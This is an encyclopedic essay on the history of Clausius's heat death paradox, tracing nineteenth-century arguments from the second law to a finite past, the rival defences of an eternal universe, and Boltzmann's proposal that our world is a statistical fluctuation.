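# Clausius's heat death paradox: why an eternal universe is not already in equilibrium

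## How the second law led to the heat death and to a finite past

The heat death paradox, or Clausius's paradox, is a nineteenth-century argument against a universe that has existed for ever. Heat flows from hot things to cold ones until their temperatures match. The second law of thermodynamics generalises this to say that an isolated system, one that exchanges neither energy nor matter with its surroundings, moves towards equilibrium, a state in which nothing more can happen. If the universe is isolated and infinitely old, it should already have reached that state. Yet the stars still shine and the space between them is cold, so either the past is finite or the law does not hold everywhere and always.

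Physicists in the 1850s first used the second law to predict the heat death, a future in which the whole universe reaches equilibrium. The inference that the past is finite followed within two years, but it was hardly used until the late 1860s, and the people who then took it up disagreed about how much it proved.

### Entropy and equilibrium

In 1850 the German physicist Rudolf Clausius based the theory of heat on two principles. The first is that energy is conserved when heat turns into work or work into heat. The second is that no machine running in a cycle can by itself carry heat from a colder body to a hotter one. It took him another fifteen years to express the second principle as a quantity, which he named entropy in *Ueber verschiedene für die Anwendung bequeme Formen der Hauptgleichungen der mechanischen Wärmetheorie* (1865). He took the name from a Greek word for transformation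 and chose its form to resemble "energy".

When a body takes in a small amount of heat dQ at absolute temperature T, and does so reversibly, its entropy S changes by

dS = dQ/T.

"Reversibly" means so gently that a tiny change in conditions would reverse the process. Real processes are less gentle, but the definition still applies to them because a body's entropy depends only on its present state. The entropy difference between two states is the sum of dQ/T along any reversible route from one to the other.

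Suppose 1,000 joules of heat pass from a body at 400 K to a body at 300 K, both so large that their temperatures hardly change. The hot body loses 1,000/400 = 2.5 joules per kelvin (J/K) of entropy, and the cold body gains 1,000/300, or about 3.33 J/K. Total entropy rises by about 0.83 J/K, while total energy stays the same. A perfect engine running between the two bodies could have turned 250 of those 1,000 joules into work (300 K times the entropy increase), but once the heat has flowed directly to the cold body, the two bodies can no longer supply that work.

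The reverse flow would lower the total entropy by 0.83 J/K, and it never happens unaided. A refrigerator moves heat from cold to hot, but running it raises entropy elsewhere by at least as much as the heat transfer lowers it. Entropy can therefore fall in one part of an isolated system while the total does not.

That general statement follows from a result Clausius reached in 1854. When a system returns to its starting state, the sum of dQ/T over the cycle is zero if every step was reversible and negative if any step was not. An isolated system that changes by itself from state A to state B exchanges no heat with its surroundings, so this change adds nothing to the sum. Returning the system to A by a reversible route adds S(A) − S(B). The sum for the round trip cannot be positive, so S(B) is at least as large as S(A).

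Entropy stops rising when no difference, such as one in temperature, remains to drive the increase. Two identical blocks at 400 K and 300 K, touching inside a perfectly insulating box, settle at 350 K and stay there. All their energy is still in the box, but none of it can do work. This is equilibrium, the state of maximum entropy. Ludwig Boltzmann later explained entropy by counting arrangements of molecules, but the argument about the universe began without that explanation.

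### The prediction of a heat death

William Thomson, the Glasgow physicist who later became Lord Kelvin, preferred to speak of the dissipation of energy. His short paper *On a Universal Tendency in Nature to the Dissipation of Mechanical Energy* (1852) starts from steam engines. Friction, heat conduction and most absorption of light turn usable energy into a form that nobody can fully convert back. Thomson estimated that even the best engines irrecoverably lost at least three-quarters of the work spent in friction. He extended the principle to the whole material world, though he said only that living matter "probably" obeyed it. This first published statement made predictions about both the past and the future, but only for the Earth. Thomson concluded that the Earth must have been unfit for human beings within a finite time past, and must be so again within a finite time to come, unless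 something happened that present laws make impossible.

Hermann von Helmholtz applied the idea to the universe in a popular lecture at Königsberg on 7 February 1854. He divided the world's energy (he still called it "force") into a part that is heat and must remain heat, and a part that can still change form, namely the heat of the warmer bodies and mechanical, chemical, electrical and magnetic energy. Every natural process enlarges the first part at the expense of the second. Left to itself, the universe would end with all its energy as heat at a single temperature, and from then on would be "condemned to a state of eternal rest". Helmholtz credited Thomson with seeing this, and warned that the law still needed testing. He also put the end "after an infinite period of time", which is hard to reconcile with the later argument about the past, because if equilibrium takes forever to arrive,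 its absence today is poor evidence that the world is young.

Clausius took up the subject ten years later, in an 1864 paper defending the second law against the Scottish engineer William Rankine's suggestion that radiant heat might somewhere come to a focus again. Clausius wrote that the levelling of temperatures across the universe must bring it ever closer to a state in which forces can produce no new motion. His 1865 paper closes with the two sentences that made the idea famous: the energy of the universe is constant, and its entropy tends toward a maximum.

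In context, those sentences are more tentative than their fame suggests. Clausius introduced them as a brief indication of something that would take too much room to treat fully, and he credited Thomson with first drawing attention to the final state. His 1865 law extrapolated from bodies in laboratories to the whole universe. He conceded that he had not yet worked out how to assign entropy to radiant heat, which fills the space between the stars and would have to be included in any total for the universe.

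Clausius described the final state of the universe in a lecture in Frankfurt on 23 September 1867, two years after he named entropy. BRANCH's *On the Motive Power of Heat*, a chronology entry in an online history of nineteenth-century Britain, gives the same sequence. Clausius argued that the second law rules out the popular belief that the world runs in cycles, with each change in one place balanced by an opposite change elsewhere, so that everything stays the same in the long run. Changes in one direction, he said, outweigh those in the opposite direction. As entropy nears its maximum, there are fewer opportunities for further change, and at the maximum the universe would be in "a state of unchanging death". He added that the world is still very far from this limit and approaches it extremely slowly.

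### Running the law backwards

Thomson had turned the argument towards the past thirteen years before that lecture, at the Liverpool meeting of the British Association for the Advancement of Science in 1854. The thought went back to his study, around 1842, of Joseph Fourier's equation for the conduction of heat. In one dimension it reads

∂T/∂t = κ ∂²T/∂x²,

where κ measures how readily the material evens out its temperature.

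Any pattern of temperature around a metal ring of unit radius can be written as a sum of ripples, with n waves to the circuit. Under Fourier's equation, each ripple shrinks by the factor exp(−κn²t), so fine ripples vanish quickly, coarse ones slowly, and the ring tends to a single temperature whatever the starting pattern. Backwards in time the factor becomes exp(+κn²t), and the finest ripples grow fastest. If the ripples today have strengths exp(−an²), for some positive constant a, then at a time a/κ ago they were all equally strong, which corresponds to heat concentrated at one point of the ring. Before that time, the sum no longer describes a temperature. A pattern with a sharp corner could not have evolved from any earlier temperature pattern under this equation.

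This result is mathematically correct, but it proves less about the universe than Thomson first thought. If a hot poker is lying on a stone floor, conduction can explain its temperature pattern only back to the moment someone took it out of the fire. The poker existed before then, but the formula breaks down for earlier times because something other than conduction set up the pattern.

In the 1854 address Thomson concluded that anyone tracing the laws of physics backwards must reach, at some finite time, "a state of matter derivable from no antecedent by natural laws". He proposed that the gravitational energy of scattered matter was the created source of all present motion, heat and light, and said that scientists could point to nothing before it except the will of a Creator. But he admitted that nobody had ever observed such an underivable state, and that scientists were entitled to look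 for mechanical causes of any condition of matter, however remote.

The next clear version came from Athanase Dupré, an expert on the theory of heat at Rennes in France. He pointed out in 1866 that conservation of energy alone might let the present order last for ever, but that the second law rules this out and can have operated only for a limited time. He wrote that there had certainly been a beginning. The Paris philosopher Elme-Marie Caro used the argument in *Le matérialisme et la science* (1868), a polemic against materialists such as Ludwig Büchner, to deny that the motions of matter in their present forms could be eternal. Neither man inferred outright that God had created the world, though Caro clearly welcomed the argument's support for that belief.

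James Clerk Maxwell saw a notice of Caro's book in the *Saturday Review* and wrote about it to the Oxford scholar Mark Pattison in April 1868. Maxwell observed that a strict materialist believes everything depends on matter in motion, and that the laws of motion work equally well forwards or backwards in time. If every motion were exactly reversed, all of history would replay backwards, with living things going from the grave to the cradle. The second law breaks that symmetry and leads to "a beginning & an end". In a further letter, he described the end as a distribution of energy that could no longer change unless some agent intervened. This agent would not have to create matter or energy, only redirect it.

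Maxwell made the argument public in an 1870 address to the British Association, reprinted in *Five of Maxwell's Papers*. He again used Fourier's formula, which, traced back in time, reaches a critical value and "becomes absurd" the instant before. That critical moment lies a finite interval before the present. Maxwell does not bring God into this passage. He does appeal to faith a little earlier in the address, when discussing the fact that hydrogen molecules on Earth and in the stars are exactly alike and that no power in nature can now alter them. From the dissipation of energy he inferred a limit only to the age of "the observed order of things", in the careful wording of his 1871 textbook.

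His friend Peter Guthrie Tait put it more bluntly to the same association in 1871. He said that the present order of things had not evolved through infinite past time under the laws now at work, but must have had a distinct beginning, in a state produced by causes that no longer act. In 1911 the physicist Arthur Haas argued in the same way from radioactive decay. If radioactive elements had been decaying forever, they should be gone by now.

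### From a beginning to a creator

The historian Helge Kragh calls this line of reasoning the entropic creation argument. The name covers claims of very different strength, and writers who used the argument often switched between them without saying so.

The most modest claim is that the changes now under way started a finite time ago. This follows if the second law has always applied to the whole universe and equilibrium takes only a finite time to reach. In 1873 Balfour Stewart, a physicist in Manchester, compared the universe to a candle, which may perhaps have stood unlit for ever but cannot have been burning from eternity. The argument does not show that the universe itself has a finite age. Most writers of the period assumed that matter already existed before the beginning they spoke of, as a cold gas or a chaos of particles, and that the beginning was the moment when it started to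 condense. Thermodynamics has no bearing on the further claims needed to argue for creation by God: that the first change had a cause, that the cause lay outside nature, and that it was a divine mind.

In the winter of 1868–69, Franz Brentano, a Catholic priest teaching philosophy at Würzburg, lectured there on the law of entropy and its meaning for metaphysics. His colleague Adolf Fick, a physiologist, was giving his own argument for a finite past at the time. Brentano held that since the world's development leads to an end, it must have had a beginning, and that before then the universe had no supply of energy. He argued that nature could not have given itself this energy, because the law of conservation forbids it, so something beyond the world must have supplied it. From there he argued for an intelligence, then for the sole first cause of everything, and finally for an infinitely perfect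 being.

Brentano's argument has a problem even before it reaches theology. By the second law, energy becomes less usable over time, but that gives no reason to think there was ever a time without energy. Brentano also cited conservation of energy in support, but it counts against him, because if the law held at every earlier time, the total was always what it is now. A universe that began its changes with all its energy and very little entropy would satisfy both laws without needing energy from outside. Few of his contemporaries had the chance to raise this objection, since the lectures were published only in 1929, after his death.

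The argument reached a much larger public in Britain. Stewart and Tait published *The Unseen Universe* anonymously in 1875, and it had gone through fourteen editions by 1888. They held that the visible universe had begun and would end, and that an intelligent agency had brought it about. But they also held that every state of things must have an antecedent, which they called the principle of continuity, so they placed that agency in a second, invisible universe that had always existed. The mathematician William Kingdon Clifford reasonably asked how anyone could know that the laws of physics applied there.

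In 1880 the Cambridge physicist George Gabriel Stokes presented the argument to the Victoria Institute, a society for defending Scripture against hostile science. He said the present state of things was "something that had a beginning", or at least that an entirely different state had preceded it. The physics supports only the second claim, but Stokes too concluded that God had created the universe.

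Some of the sharper doubts came from the clergy. Stanley Gibson, an Essex rector, found the argument suggestive in 1875 but asked whether it was safe to call a phenomenon supernatural merely because its natural cause was unknown. The Scottish theologian Alexander Bruce complained in 1892 that a God who only shapes an existing chaos belongs to pagan tradition. Christian doctrine held that God also created matter, which the second law could not show.

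### Clausius's name and Thomson's essay

Clausius had nearly everything he needed to state the paradox that bears his name. His Frankfurt lecture describes a universe that changes in one direction, towards a limit it is still far from reaching. If its past were infinite, it would already have reached that limit. But the passages of 1864, 1865 and 1867 for which he is known on this subject are all about the future, and his later textbook, more than a thousand pages long in its third edition, leaves out cosmology. The closest link between him and the paradox is that Fick, who did draw the conclusion in print in 1869, dedicated his book to Clausius. Unless some little-quoted page shows otherwise, Clausius deserves credit for the heat death and for the argument against a cyclic universe, and Thomson, Dupré and those who followed them deserve credit for the inference to a finite past.

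The other text usually named as the source is an essay by Thomson. COVE's *On the Age of the Sun's Heat*, an online chronology entry, dates the essay to March 1862 and describes it as part of an attack on the timescale behind Darwin's *Origin of Species*. The essay does contain a finite-past argument, but it is about the Sun. A finite body cannot hold an infinite store of heat, and the Sun has been losing heat for as long as it has been hot, so it cannot always have been hot. Thomson thought that the Sun had most probably not lit the Earth for as long as 100 million years, and almost certainly not for 500 million. The form of his reasoning was sound, but his numbers were far too low because he did not know about nuclear fusion, which has kept the Sun shining for about 4.6 billion years.

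The essay's view of the universe is nearly the opposite of the one people cite it for. Thomson wrote that universal rest and death would be inevitable "if the universe were finite and left to obey existing laws", but he did not believe it was finite. He found it impossible to conceive a limit to the extent of matter, and concluded that science points to "an endless progress, through an endless space" rather than to a clock running down and stopping for good. Such a universe need never reach equilibrium, so we can't infer anything about its age from the fact that it hasn't.

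## What the argument assumes, and the defences of an eternal universe

The heat death paradox is a conflict among three claims: the second law has always governed the whole universe, the past is infinite, and the universe is still far from equilibrium. Hardly anyone disputed the third, since the Sun shines in a cold sky, so people argued over which of the other two to give up.

Adolf Fick concluded that if the second law holds universally, the world came into existence a finite time ago, in an event outside the chain of natural causes. In popular lectures published in 1869 as *Die Naturkraefte in ihrer Wechselbeziehung*, he argued that the world must reach its final state within a finite time of any conceivable starting state, meaning any state without infinite speeds or an infinite scattering of matter. A world that had always existed would therefore already be in its final state. The only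 way he could see to avoid a beginning was a serious fault in the law, and he doubted that there was one.

The German chemist Carl Friedrich Mohr took that escape in the same year. He assumed that the world had no beginning and inferred that the levelling-out Clausius predicted can never happen, because if it has not happened by now it never will. Mohr had a weak grasp of the theory. He used "entropy" as a name for the heat death itself, and he wrote that the maximum must have been reached an infinite time ago, which is hard to reconcile with the rest of his argument. But he and Fick both relied on the premise that an eternal world under a universal second law would already be dead, from which Fick concluded that the world is not eternal, while Mohr concluded that the law is not universal.

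Svante Arrhenius, a Swedish chemist and Nobel laureate, sided with Mohr but knew the physics far better. In *Worlds in the Making* (1908) he agreed that if Clausius were right, the heat death should already have occurred. He rejected the idea that the universe had a beginning, because all its energy would then have originated at the moment of creation, contrary to the law that energy is constant. Like Brentano, he overlooked that a beginning requires low entropy, not new energy. This left him with the conviction, stated in his preface, that the universe has always been essentially what it is now.

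### The missing premise

The conditional that all three men accepted does not follow from Fick's premise that every past state leads to equilibrium within some finite time. He needs a single length of time that is long enough for all past states.

Suppose equilibrium will arrive one billion years from now. The state of the world a billion years ago then needed two billion years to reach it, the state ten billion years ago needed eleven billion, and the state n billion years ago needed n + 1 billion. All these times are finite, as Fick requires, yet the past can be infinite with equilibrium still in the future. The time a system takes to reach equilibrium from a given state is its relaxation time, and here it grows without limit as one goes back. If no past state had a relaxation time above 50 billion years, Fick would be right, because the state of 60 billion years ago would have led to equilibrium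 at least 10 billion years before the present.

A simple formula shows that the three original claims are consistent. Let the entropy of the universe be

S(t) = S_max/(1 + e^(−t/τ)),

where t runs over all times, past and future, and τ is some fixed length of time. The rate of change is

dS/dt = (S/τ)(1 − S/S_max),

which is always positive, because S always lies between zero and S_max. At t = 0 the entropy is half its maximum. At 10τ earlier it was about 0.0045 per cent of the maximum, and 10τ later it will be about 99.995 per cent. There is no first moment, and the entropy never quite reaches S_max.

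The formula is still a counterexample to Fick's inference if equilibrium means coming within 1 per cent of the maximum entropy. The entropy gets that close about 4.6τ after t = 0. The wait is therefore 104.6τ from a starting point 100τ before t = 0, and 1,004.6τ from one 1,000τ before. It is finite from every starting point, but it has no upper bound across all of them.

Within five years, Fick had turned his argument against the second law. The Munich astronomer Hugo von Seeliger quotes the short 1874 paper in which he did so in *Über die Anwendung der Naturgesetze auf das Universum* (1909). Fick argues there that if change had gone only one way over an infinite past, either the present laws did not yet hold an infinite time ago, or speeds or temperature differences were then infinite, which is unthinkable. By 1874 he had read Boltzmann and thought the second law only highly probable, so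 he counted the absurdity against the law.

Seeliger thought that Fick had found an insurmountable difficulty for any one-way development without limits in space and time. But even if the past has no beginning, every moment in it is a finite number of years ago, so temperature differences could grow without limit as one goes back and still be finite at each moment. They also need not grow without limit. In the formula above, entropy changes by a finite amount, half of S_max, over the entire infinite past before t = 0.

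### What would make the argument valid

Two further conditions repair the argument. Suppose that entropy cannot lie below some floor S_min, and that it has always risen by at least an amount c per year. Over A years it has then risen by at least cA. The whole rise cannot exceed S_now − S_min, so the age of the universe satisfies

A ≤ (S_now − S_min)/c.

If the entropy of a sealed box is now 1,000 J/K above its lower limit and has never risen by less than 1 J/K in a year, the box is at most 1,000 years old. This conclusion needs both the lower limit and the minimum rate. Without a lower limit, the entropy could have risen by 1 J/K every year through an infinite past. Even with a limit, if there were no minimum rate, the entropy could have risen by 1 J/K last year, half as much the year before, a quarter the year before that, and so on through an infinite past, for a total of only 2 J/K.

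Modern physics gives good support for a lower limit on entropy, though nineteenth-century physics did not. Clausius's dQ/T fixes only differences in entropy, and in the classical theory of an ideal gas, entropy falls without limit as the gas shrinks or cools. But quantum theory allows a finite system with finite energy only a finite number of distinct states. Entropy depends on the logarithm of the number of states consistent with what we can observe, and since there is always at least one, the entropy of such a system cannot be negative.

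The assumption of a minimum rate is harder to defend. Under the second law, entropy cannot fall, but it need not rise at any particular rate. A mixture of hydrogen and oxygen is far from equilibrium, yet it can sit in a cold flask for a very long time until something ignites it. The eternal past might have been like that, with very low entropy and almost nothing happening.

The Irish geologist John Joly proposed a past of roughly this kind in 1892. He argued that progressive change cannot have gone on for ever, just as an ember raked from a fire 1,000 years ago must be cold by now, and all the more so if the time is multiplied by a million. But he found an absolute beginning unthinkable, so he imagined that matter had spent "an active but unprogressive eternity" without gravity, until it somehow acquired gravity and the present development began. This keeps the past infinite but requires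 an event that nothing in the earlier state explains, which is much like the beginning Joly wanted to avoid.

A similar difficulty arises for any long quiet past. Suppose a dormant universe has one chance in a trillion of becoming active in any given year. The chance that it stays dormant for 100 trillion years is about e^(−100), less than one in 10^43, and over an infinite past the chance is zero. For the universe to have been dormant through an infinite past and then become active, its yearly chance of becoming active must have been smaller the further back one goes, or something outside it must have intervened. Such a past is logically possible, but it requires a very particular kind of physics.

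A weaker result holds even without a minimum rate of entropy increase. If entropy has a floor and never falls, the total time during which it rose at c or faster cannot exceed (S_now − S_min)/c, however long the gaps between those periods. A finite, isolated universe can therefore have been as active as ours, with stars radiating heat into cold space, for only a limited total time. Maxwell claimed about this much when he wrote of "the observed order of things". Anyone who argues that this activity is eternal has to show either that something can lower entropy again or that the law does not apply to the universe.

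### Ways of winding the universe up again

William Rankine made the earliest attempt at a defence, at the British Association's meeting in Belfast in 1852. He supposed that the medium carrying light between the stars has a boundary, with empty space beyond, and is perfectly transparent, so that it never warms up. Radiant heat would reflect from the boundary and gather again at foci. A dead star drifting through a focus would vaporise and break up into its chemical elements, ready to release energy again. Rankine wondered whether some of the bright objects in distant space were such foci rather than stars.

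Clausius's answer of 1864 drew on Gustav Kirchhoff's recent work on black-body radiation. He calculated that rays of heat, however concentrated, cannot by themselves carry heat from a colder body to a hotter one. This is because light can travel along the same path in either direction. Mirrors that gather a cool body's rays onto a hot one also carry the hot body's rays back, and the hot body emits more. For the same reason, a burning glass of any size cannot heat its target above the temperature of the Sun's surface, about 5,800 K.

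This leaves Rankine's foci possible but makes them far less useful. Perfectly refocused light from a living star could reheat a dead one, because heat would still flow from hotter to colder matter. But such focusing at best leaves total entropy unchanged, while every burning star and every warming grain of dust increases it. The foci might postpone the heat death, but they could not repeatedly undo it. Rankine also needed a reflecting boundary around the stars, and he had no evidence for one.

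Robert Mayer, one of the discoverers of the conservation of energy, hoped that collisions between stars could keep the universe from reaching equilibrium. In 1869 he wrote that if two stars the size of the Sun collided, their matter would disperse through space, an idea he had heard from Edward Brayley in London. New stars could then form from the debris. But a collision only turns energy of motion into heat, which then radiates away. A finite number of stars has a finite amount of this energy of motion, so collisions can renew the stars only a limited number of times.

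Arrhenius proposed a more elaborate mechanism, in which hot suns would radiate heat to cold nebulae, clouds of gas and dust that could supposedly absorb it and stay cool. The pressure of light would also drive dust from the suns into the nebulae, which would store matter and energy for later suns. The entropy that rose in the suns would fall again in the nebulae, in an endless cycle. Seeliger describes a related scheme in which unusually fast molecules escape from the atmosphere of a cold body and reach a warmer one, heating it further. He thought this could produce noticeable large-scale exceptions to the second law.

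The French mathematician Henri Poincaré examined Arrhenius's scheme in lectures on cosmogony published in 1911. The phrase "Arrhenius' demon" compares the nebulae to Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being that makes heat flow from cold to hot by sorting fast molecules from slow ones. Poincaré concluded that the nebulae might delay the heat death, perhaps for a very long time, but could not prevent it. Schemes of this type often go wrong by counting only part of the entropy change. When the fastest molecules escape from a cup of hot coffee, the liquid cools and its entropy falls, but the vapour spreads through the room and gains more entropy than the coffee loses. Gas escaping from a nebula has far more room to spread into. Arrhenius seems to have accepted part of the criticism, since later editions of his book added collisions between nebulae, which have the same limit as Mayer's collisions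 between stars.

### Does an infinite universe escape?

Defenders of an eternal universe could also appeal to infinite space, as Thomson had done in 1862. They claimed that an infinite universe never reaches equilibrium and, separately, that it has no total entropy to which the second law could apply.

The German psychologist Wilhelm Wundt argued in 1877 that the universe cannot reach equilibrium. He pictured a finite amount of matter, mostly in our own neighbourhood, thinning out towards nothing in infinite space. Equilibrium would then take an infinite time, so the maximum of entropy "can never be reached in reality". This is correct for a gas spreading into empty space. If N molecules of an ideal gas double their volume at constant temperature, their entropy rises by Nk ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Infinite space always has room for another doubling, so the entropy has no maximum.

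But a universe can be lifeless without having reached maximum entropy. The astrophysicist Karl Friedrich Zöllner had pointed out in 1872 that a finite amount of matter in infinite space would thin out to zero density over an infinite time. If Wundt's universe had always existed, we would expect it to be almost empty by now. Zöllner proposed instead that space is positively curved, so that it has a finite volume but no edge, and bodies moving apart eventually come together again. Wundt correctly objected that such a universe would suffer heat death, since a closed space has no outside and is therefore isolated.

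Wundt's defence does not affect the repaired argument either, because the limit on the universe's age does not depend on S_max. If entropy has no maximum, it can go on rising forever, but this does not lengthen the past, whose length depends on the minimum entropy and the rate of increase. In modern cosmology, physicists combine the idea that entropy has no maximum with other assumptions about the past.

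Seeliger objected more radically that an infinite universe, taken as a finished whole, has no properties at all. The only way to give "the entropy of the universe" a meaning, he argued, is to take larger and larger regions and see whether the law approaches a definite limit. He concluded that it does not, because every region, however large, exchanges unknown amounts of energy with larger ones outside it and so is never fully isolated. Seeliger thought Clausius might have come to see this, because he could not find the sentences of 1865 in Clausius's later summaries. But Clausius repeated the claim about entropy in Frankfurt in 1867.

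Seeliger considered and rejected a ready answer. A cube of side L has a surface area of 6L² and a volume of L³, so as the cube grows, its surface becomes negligible relative to its volume, and its exchange with the outside should become negligible too. Seeliger replied that the influence of outside masses does not depend only on the surface area, and that any amount of energy can cross the surface in a long enough time. The second point is decisive for an eternal past. If heat crosses each square metre at a steady rate, the fraction of the cube's energy exchanged in a time t grows as t/L, so a large enough cube is nearly isolated over any fixed time, but no finite cube is nearly isolated over an infinite time.

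So Seeliger was right that Clausius's sentence has no clear meaning for an infinite universe, but that does not by itself save such a universe from the paradox, which can be stated without using total entropy. Suppose that space is infinite and not expanding, that stars and gas fill it with the same average density everywhere, and that we divide it into enormous equal cubes. On average, each cube receives as much heat and entropy from its neighbours as it gives them, so its contents evolve much as they would inside perfectly reflecting walls. The total entropy is infinite, but the entropy per cube is finite, and every cube has had infinite time to run down. If relaxation times have an upper limit, every cube should be in equilibrium.

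The heat death paradox differs from Olbers's paradox, which is that the night sky is dark even though every line of sight would end on a star in an infinite, eternal and static universe with stars in every direction. A finite number of stars would solve Olbers's paradox but not the heat death paradox, because it would not explain why those stars had not burned out.

An eternal universe is easier to defend if its matter is spread unevenly. The Swedish astronomer Carl Charlier accepted in 1896 that a finite, eternal universe would already have suffered the heat death. In 1908 he proposed an infinite one in which stars form clusters, clusters form larger clusters, and so on without end. With a suitable arrangement, the average density falls as the scale grows, so there is always emptier space around a cluster to absorb its waste heat. But stars also need fuel, which endless cold space doesn't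 provide. Seeliger himself called the shining of cosmic bodies an ephemeral state, however long it lasts by ordinary standards.

Fresh fuel would have to keep arriving from farther and farther away. A universe with unlimited matter always has more farther out, which is perhaps the best case for Thomson's view that the universe need never run down. But the distant matter has also existed for ever. If it arrives unburned, something other than its distance from us must have kept it from running down during that infinite past.

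## Boltzmann's proposal that our world is a chance fluctuation

Rankine, Mayer and Arrhenius all looked for a mechanism that could reverse the universe's approach to equilibrium, and none of them found one. In 1895 the Austrian physicist Ludwig Boltzmann published the suggestion that no such mechanism is needed, because the universe as a whole is in equilibrium and always will be, and the world we see is a fluctuation, a chance and temporary fall in entropy. On this view the past can be infinite, because the second law doesn't hold at every place and time.

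### Entropy as a count of arrangements

If a box holds four molecules, and each can be in the left or right half, there are 2⁴ = 16 arrangements, all equally likely if the molecules move independently. All four molecules are on the left in only one arrangement, while six arrangements have two on each side. With 100 molecules there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ arrangements. Only one still has every molecule on the left, but about 96 per cent have between 40 and 60 molecules there.

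Boltzmann's entropy is

S = k log W,

where W is the number of arrangements that fit what we can observe, log is the natural logarithm, and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ J/K. The formula stands on his tombstone, although, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Boltzmann's Work in Statistical Physics* (2004) points out, he never wrote it down himself. For the 100 molecules, the entropy is zero when all are on the left and about 67k when they split evenly.

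This count agrees with Clausius's definition of entropy. When a gas doubles its volume, each of its N molecules has twice as many possible positions, so W grows by a factor of 2^N and the entropy rises by Nk ln 2.

But the second law is now a statement about probability. A gas left to itself spends nearly all its time in the states with the most arrangements, and the probability of finding its entropy an amount ΔS below the maximum falls as e^(−ΔS/k). For 1,000 joules of heat to pass unaided from a body at 300 K to one at 400 K, entropy would have to fall by 0.83 J/K. That is about 6 × 10²² times k, so the chance is around e^(−6 × 10²²). The laws of mechanics do not forbid this, but nobody will ever see it happen. In very small systems, small drops in entropy are common. Under a microscope, tiny particles in a fluid jiggle and occasionally rise against gravity, drawing the energy from the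 heat of the fluid.

This reading of the law changed Fick's mind in 1874. The difference between "certain" and "highly probable" hardly matters in a laboratory, but it is important over an infinite past, because even a very improbable event has had time to happen.

### Reversal and recurrence

Josef Loschmidt, Boltzmann's former teacher and colleague in Vienna, loathed the idea of a heat death and hoped to show that the second law was not absolute. Maxwell had imagined all of history running in reverse, and Loschmidt's objection of 1876 applied the same idea to a gas. If a gas has just spread from the left half of a box into the whole of it, reversing the velocity of every molecule would make it gather on the left again. For every motion that raises entropy there is another that lowers it, so mechanics alone cannot prove that entropy must rise.

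Boltzmann answered that motions that lower entropy are possible but extremely rare. Under the laws of mechanics, two different states never become the same state, and the states that began with all the gas in the left half take up no larger a share of the possible states after the gas spreads out. With 100 molecules, that share is about one part in 10³⁰ of all the states of the full box. If we pick a state of the full box at random, the chance that the gas will be entirely on the left a minute later is about one in 10³⁰.

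Statistics explain why entropy rises from a low value, but not why it was ever low. *Taming Entanglement* (2025) raises the question of why statistics that imply entropy increases towards the future shouldn't imply the same towards the past. For example, suppose we see a half-melted ice cube in a sealed flask of lukewarm water. In most of the molecular arrangements that fit what we see, there will be less ice in five minutes. But in most of them there was also less ice five minutes ago, and the cube formed by chance out of the water. We believe the cube used to be bigger because we remember it or know how ice gets into flasks, not because of the statistics. Boltzmann acknowledged in 1877 that statistics alone make a state of uniform temperature as probable in the distant past as in the distant future.

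The second objection came from a theorem that Henri Poincaré proved in 1890. It applies to particles whose forces depend only on their positions, provided that they stay within a bounded space and their speeds cannot grow without limit, which in practice means that their energy is finite. Apart from some exceptional starting states, such a system repeatedly returns as close as we like to its starting state. A pack of 52 cards gives a rough idea of why. If each shuffle perfectly interleaves the two halves and keeps the top card on top, eight shuffles restore the original order, because a fixed rule acting on a finite number of orders must eventually repeat itself. The theorem rules out an entropy that rises for ever through an infinite past and future, at least for a finite mechanical universe.

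In 1893 Poincaré noted that, if the theorem applied to the universe, the heat death would be only "a sort of slumber", and one would need only a little patience to see heat pass from a cold body to a warm one. But he saw no reason to think that the real universe met the theorem's conditions. Three years later the German mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who did not know of this remark, used the theorem against Boltzmann. In *On a Theorem of Dynamics and the Mechanical Theory of Heat*, he argued that no quantity can rise continually in a system that keeps returning to its starting state. Since he regarded the second law as established fact, he concluded that physicists had to change the mechanical theory of heat fundamentally or abandon it.

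Boltzmann agreed the theorem was correct but thought it supported him, since probability theory also predicts that a gas will return if we wait long enough. He compared Zermelo to a dice player who calculates that 1,000 ones in a row are possible and decides his dice are loaded because he has never seen it happen. Boltzmann then estimated the recurrence time for one cubic centimetre of air. He assumed 10¹⁸ molecules moving at 500 metres per second, with a total of about 2 × 10²⁷ collisions a second. He counted a velocity as restored if each of its components came back to within one metre per second of its original value.

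In the appendix to his 1896 reply, in *Wissenschaftliche Abhandlungen* (1909), Boltzmann calculated that the molecules' velocities would take a number of seconds with "many trillions of digits" to return. A German trillion is 10¹⁸, and his formula gives roughly 9 × 10¹⁸ digits. Requiring the positions to return as well multiplies the time by another number of similar size. By contrast, he estimated that an evenly spread gas whose molecules all started at the same speed would reach very nearly its equilibrium distribution of speeds in a hundred-millionth of a second.

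These figures show that no experiment could last long enough for the recurrences in Zermelo's objection to matter. But an eternal universe has had time for any number of them, so Boltzmann's reply also allows for an eternal universe that is not always in equilibrium.

### A dead universe with living regions

Boltzmann published this proposal in *Nature* in February 1895, in a letter answering British critics of the kinetic theory. One of them, Edward Culverwell, had objected that if Boltzmann were right, all the energy in the universe would be dissipated. Boltzmann replied that the universe does tend towards that state. He jokingly called the question of why it has not yet got there a "Salisburian mystery", after Lord Salisbury, who had recently lectured on the riddles that science could not solve. He then offered a solution, which he credited to his former assistant Ignaz Schütz.

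Suppose the whole universe is in equilibrium forever. States further from equilibrium are less likely to occur in any given region, but with enough regions, even a very unlikely state will probably occur in at least one. A single box of 100 molecules will almost never have all of them in its left half, yet among 10³⁰ such boxes we should expect about one that does. In general, an entropy dip of ΔS becomes likely somewhere once there are around e^(ΔS/k) regions. If the universe is large enough, we should therefore expect it to contain a world like ours. Our world will return towards equilibrium, and other worlds will form elsewhere.

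Boltzmann added observers to the proposal in a second reply to Zermelo, published in 1897. During a fluctuation, entropy falls to a minimum and then rises again, so for the universe as a whole neither direction of time is special. He compared this to space, which has no up or down of its own, although people on Earth call the direction towards the Earth's centre "down". Similarly, living beings would call the direction of lower entropy the past and the direction of higher entropy the future. Beings on opposite sides of the minimum would disagree about which way time runs, but all would find that the second law holds. *The Thermodynamic Arrow* calls this a "no-asymmetry solution", because the difference between past and future is only local.

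Boltzmann dismissed the complaint that so much dead space is a wasteful way to explain so little life. He remembered someone who had refused to believe that the Sun was 20 million German miles away, because they found it inconceivable that so much space could hold so little life.

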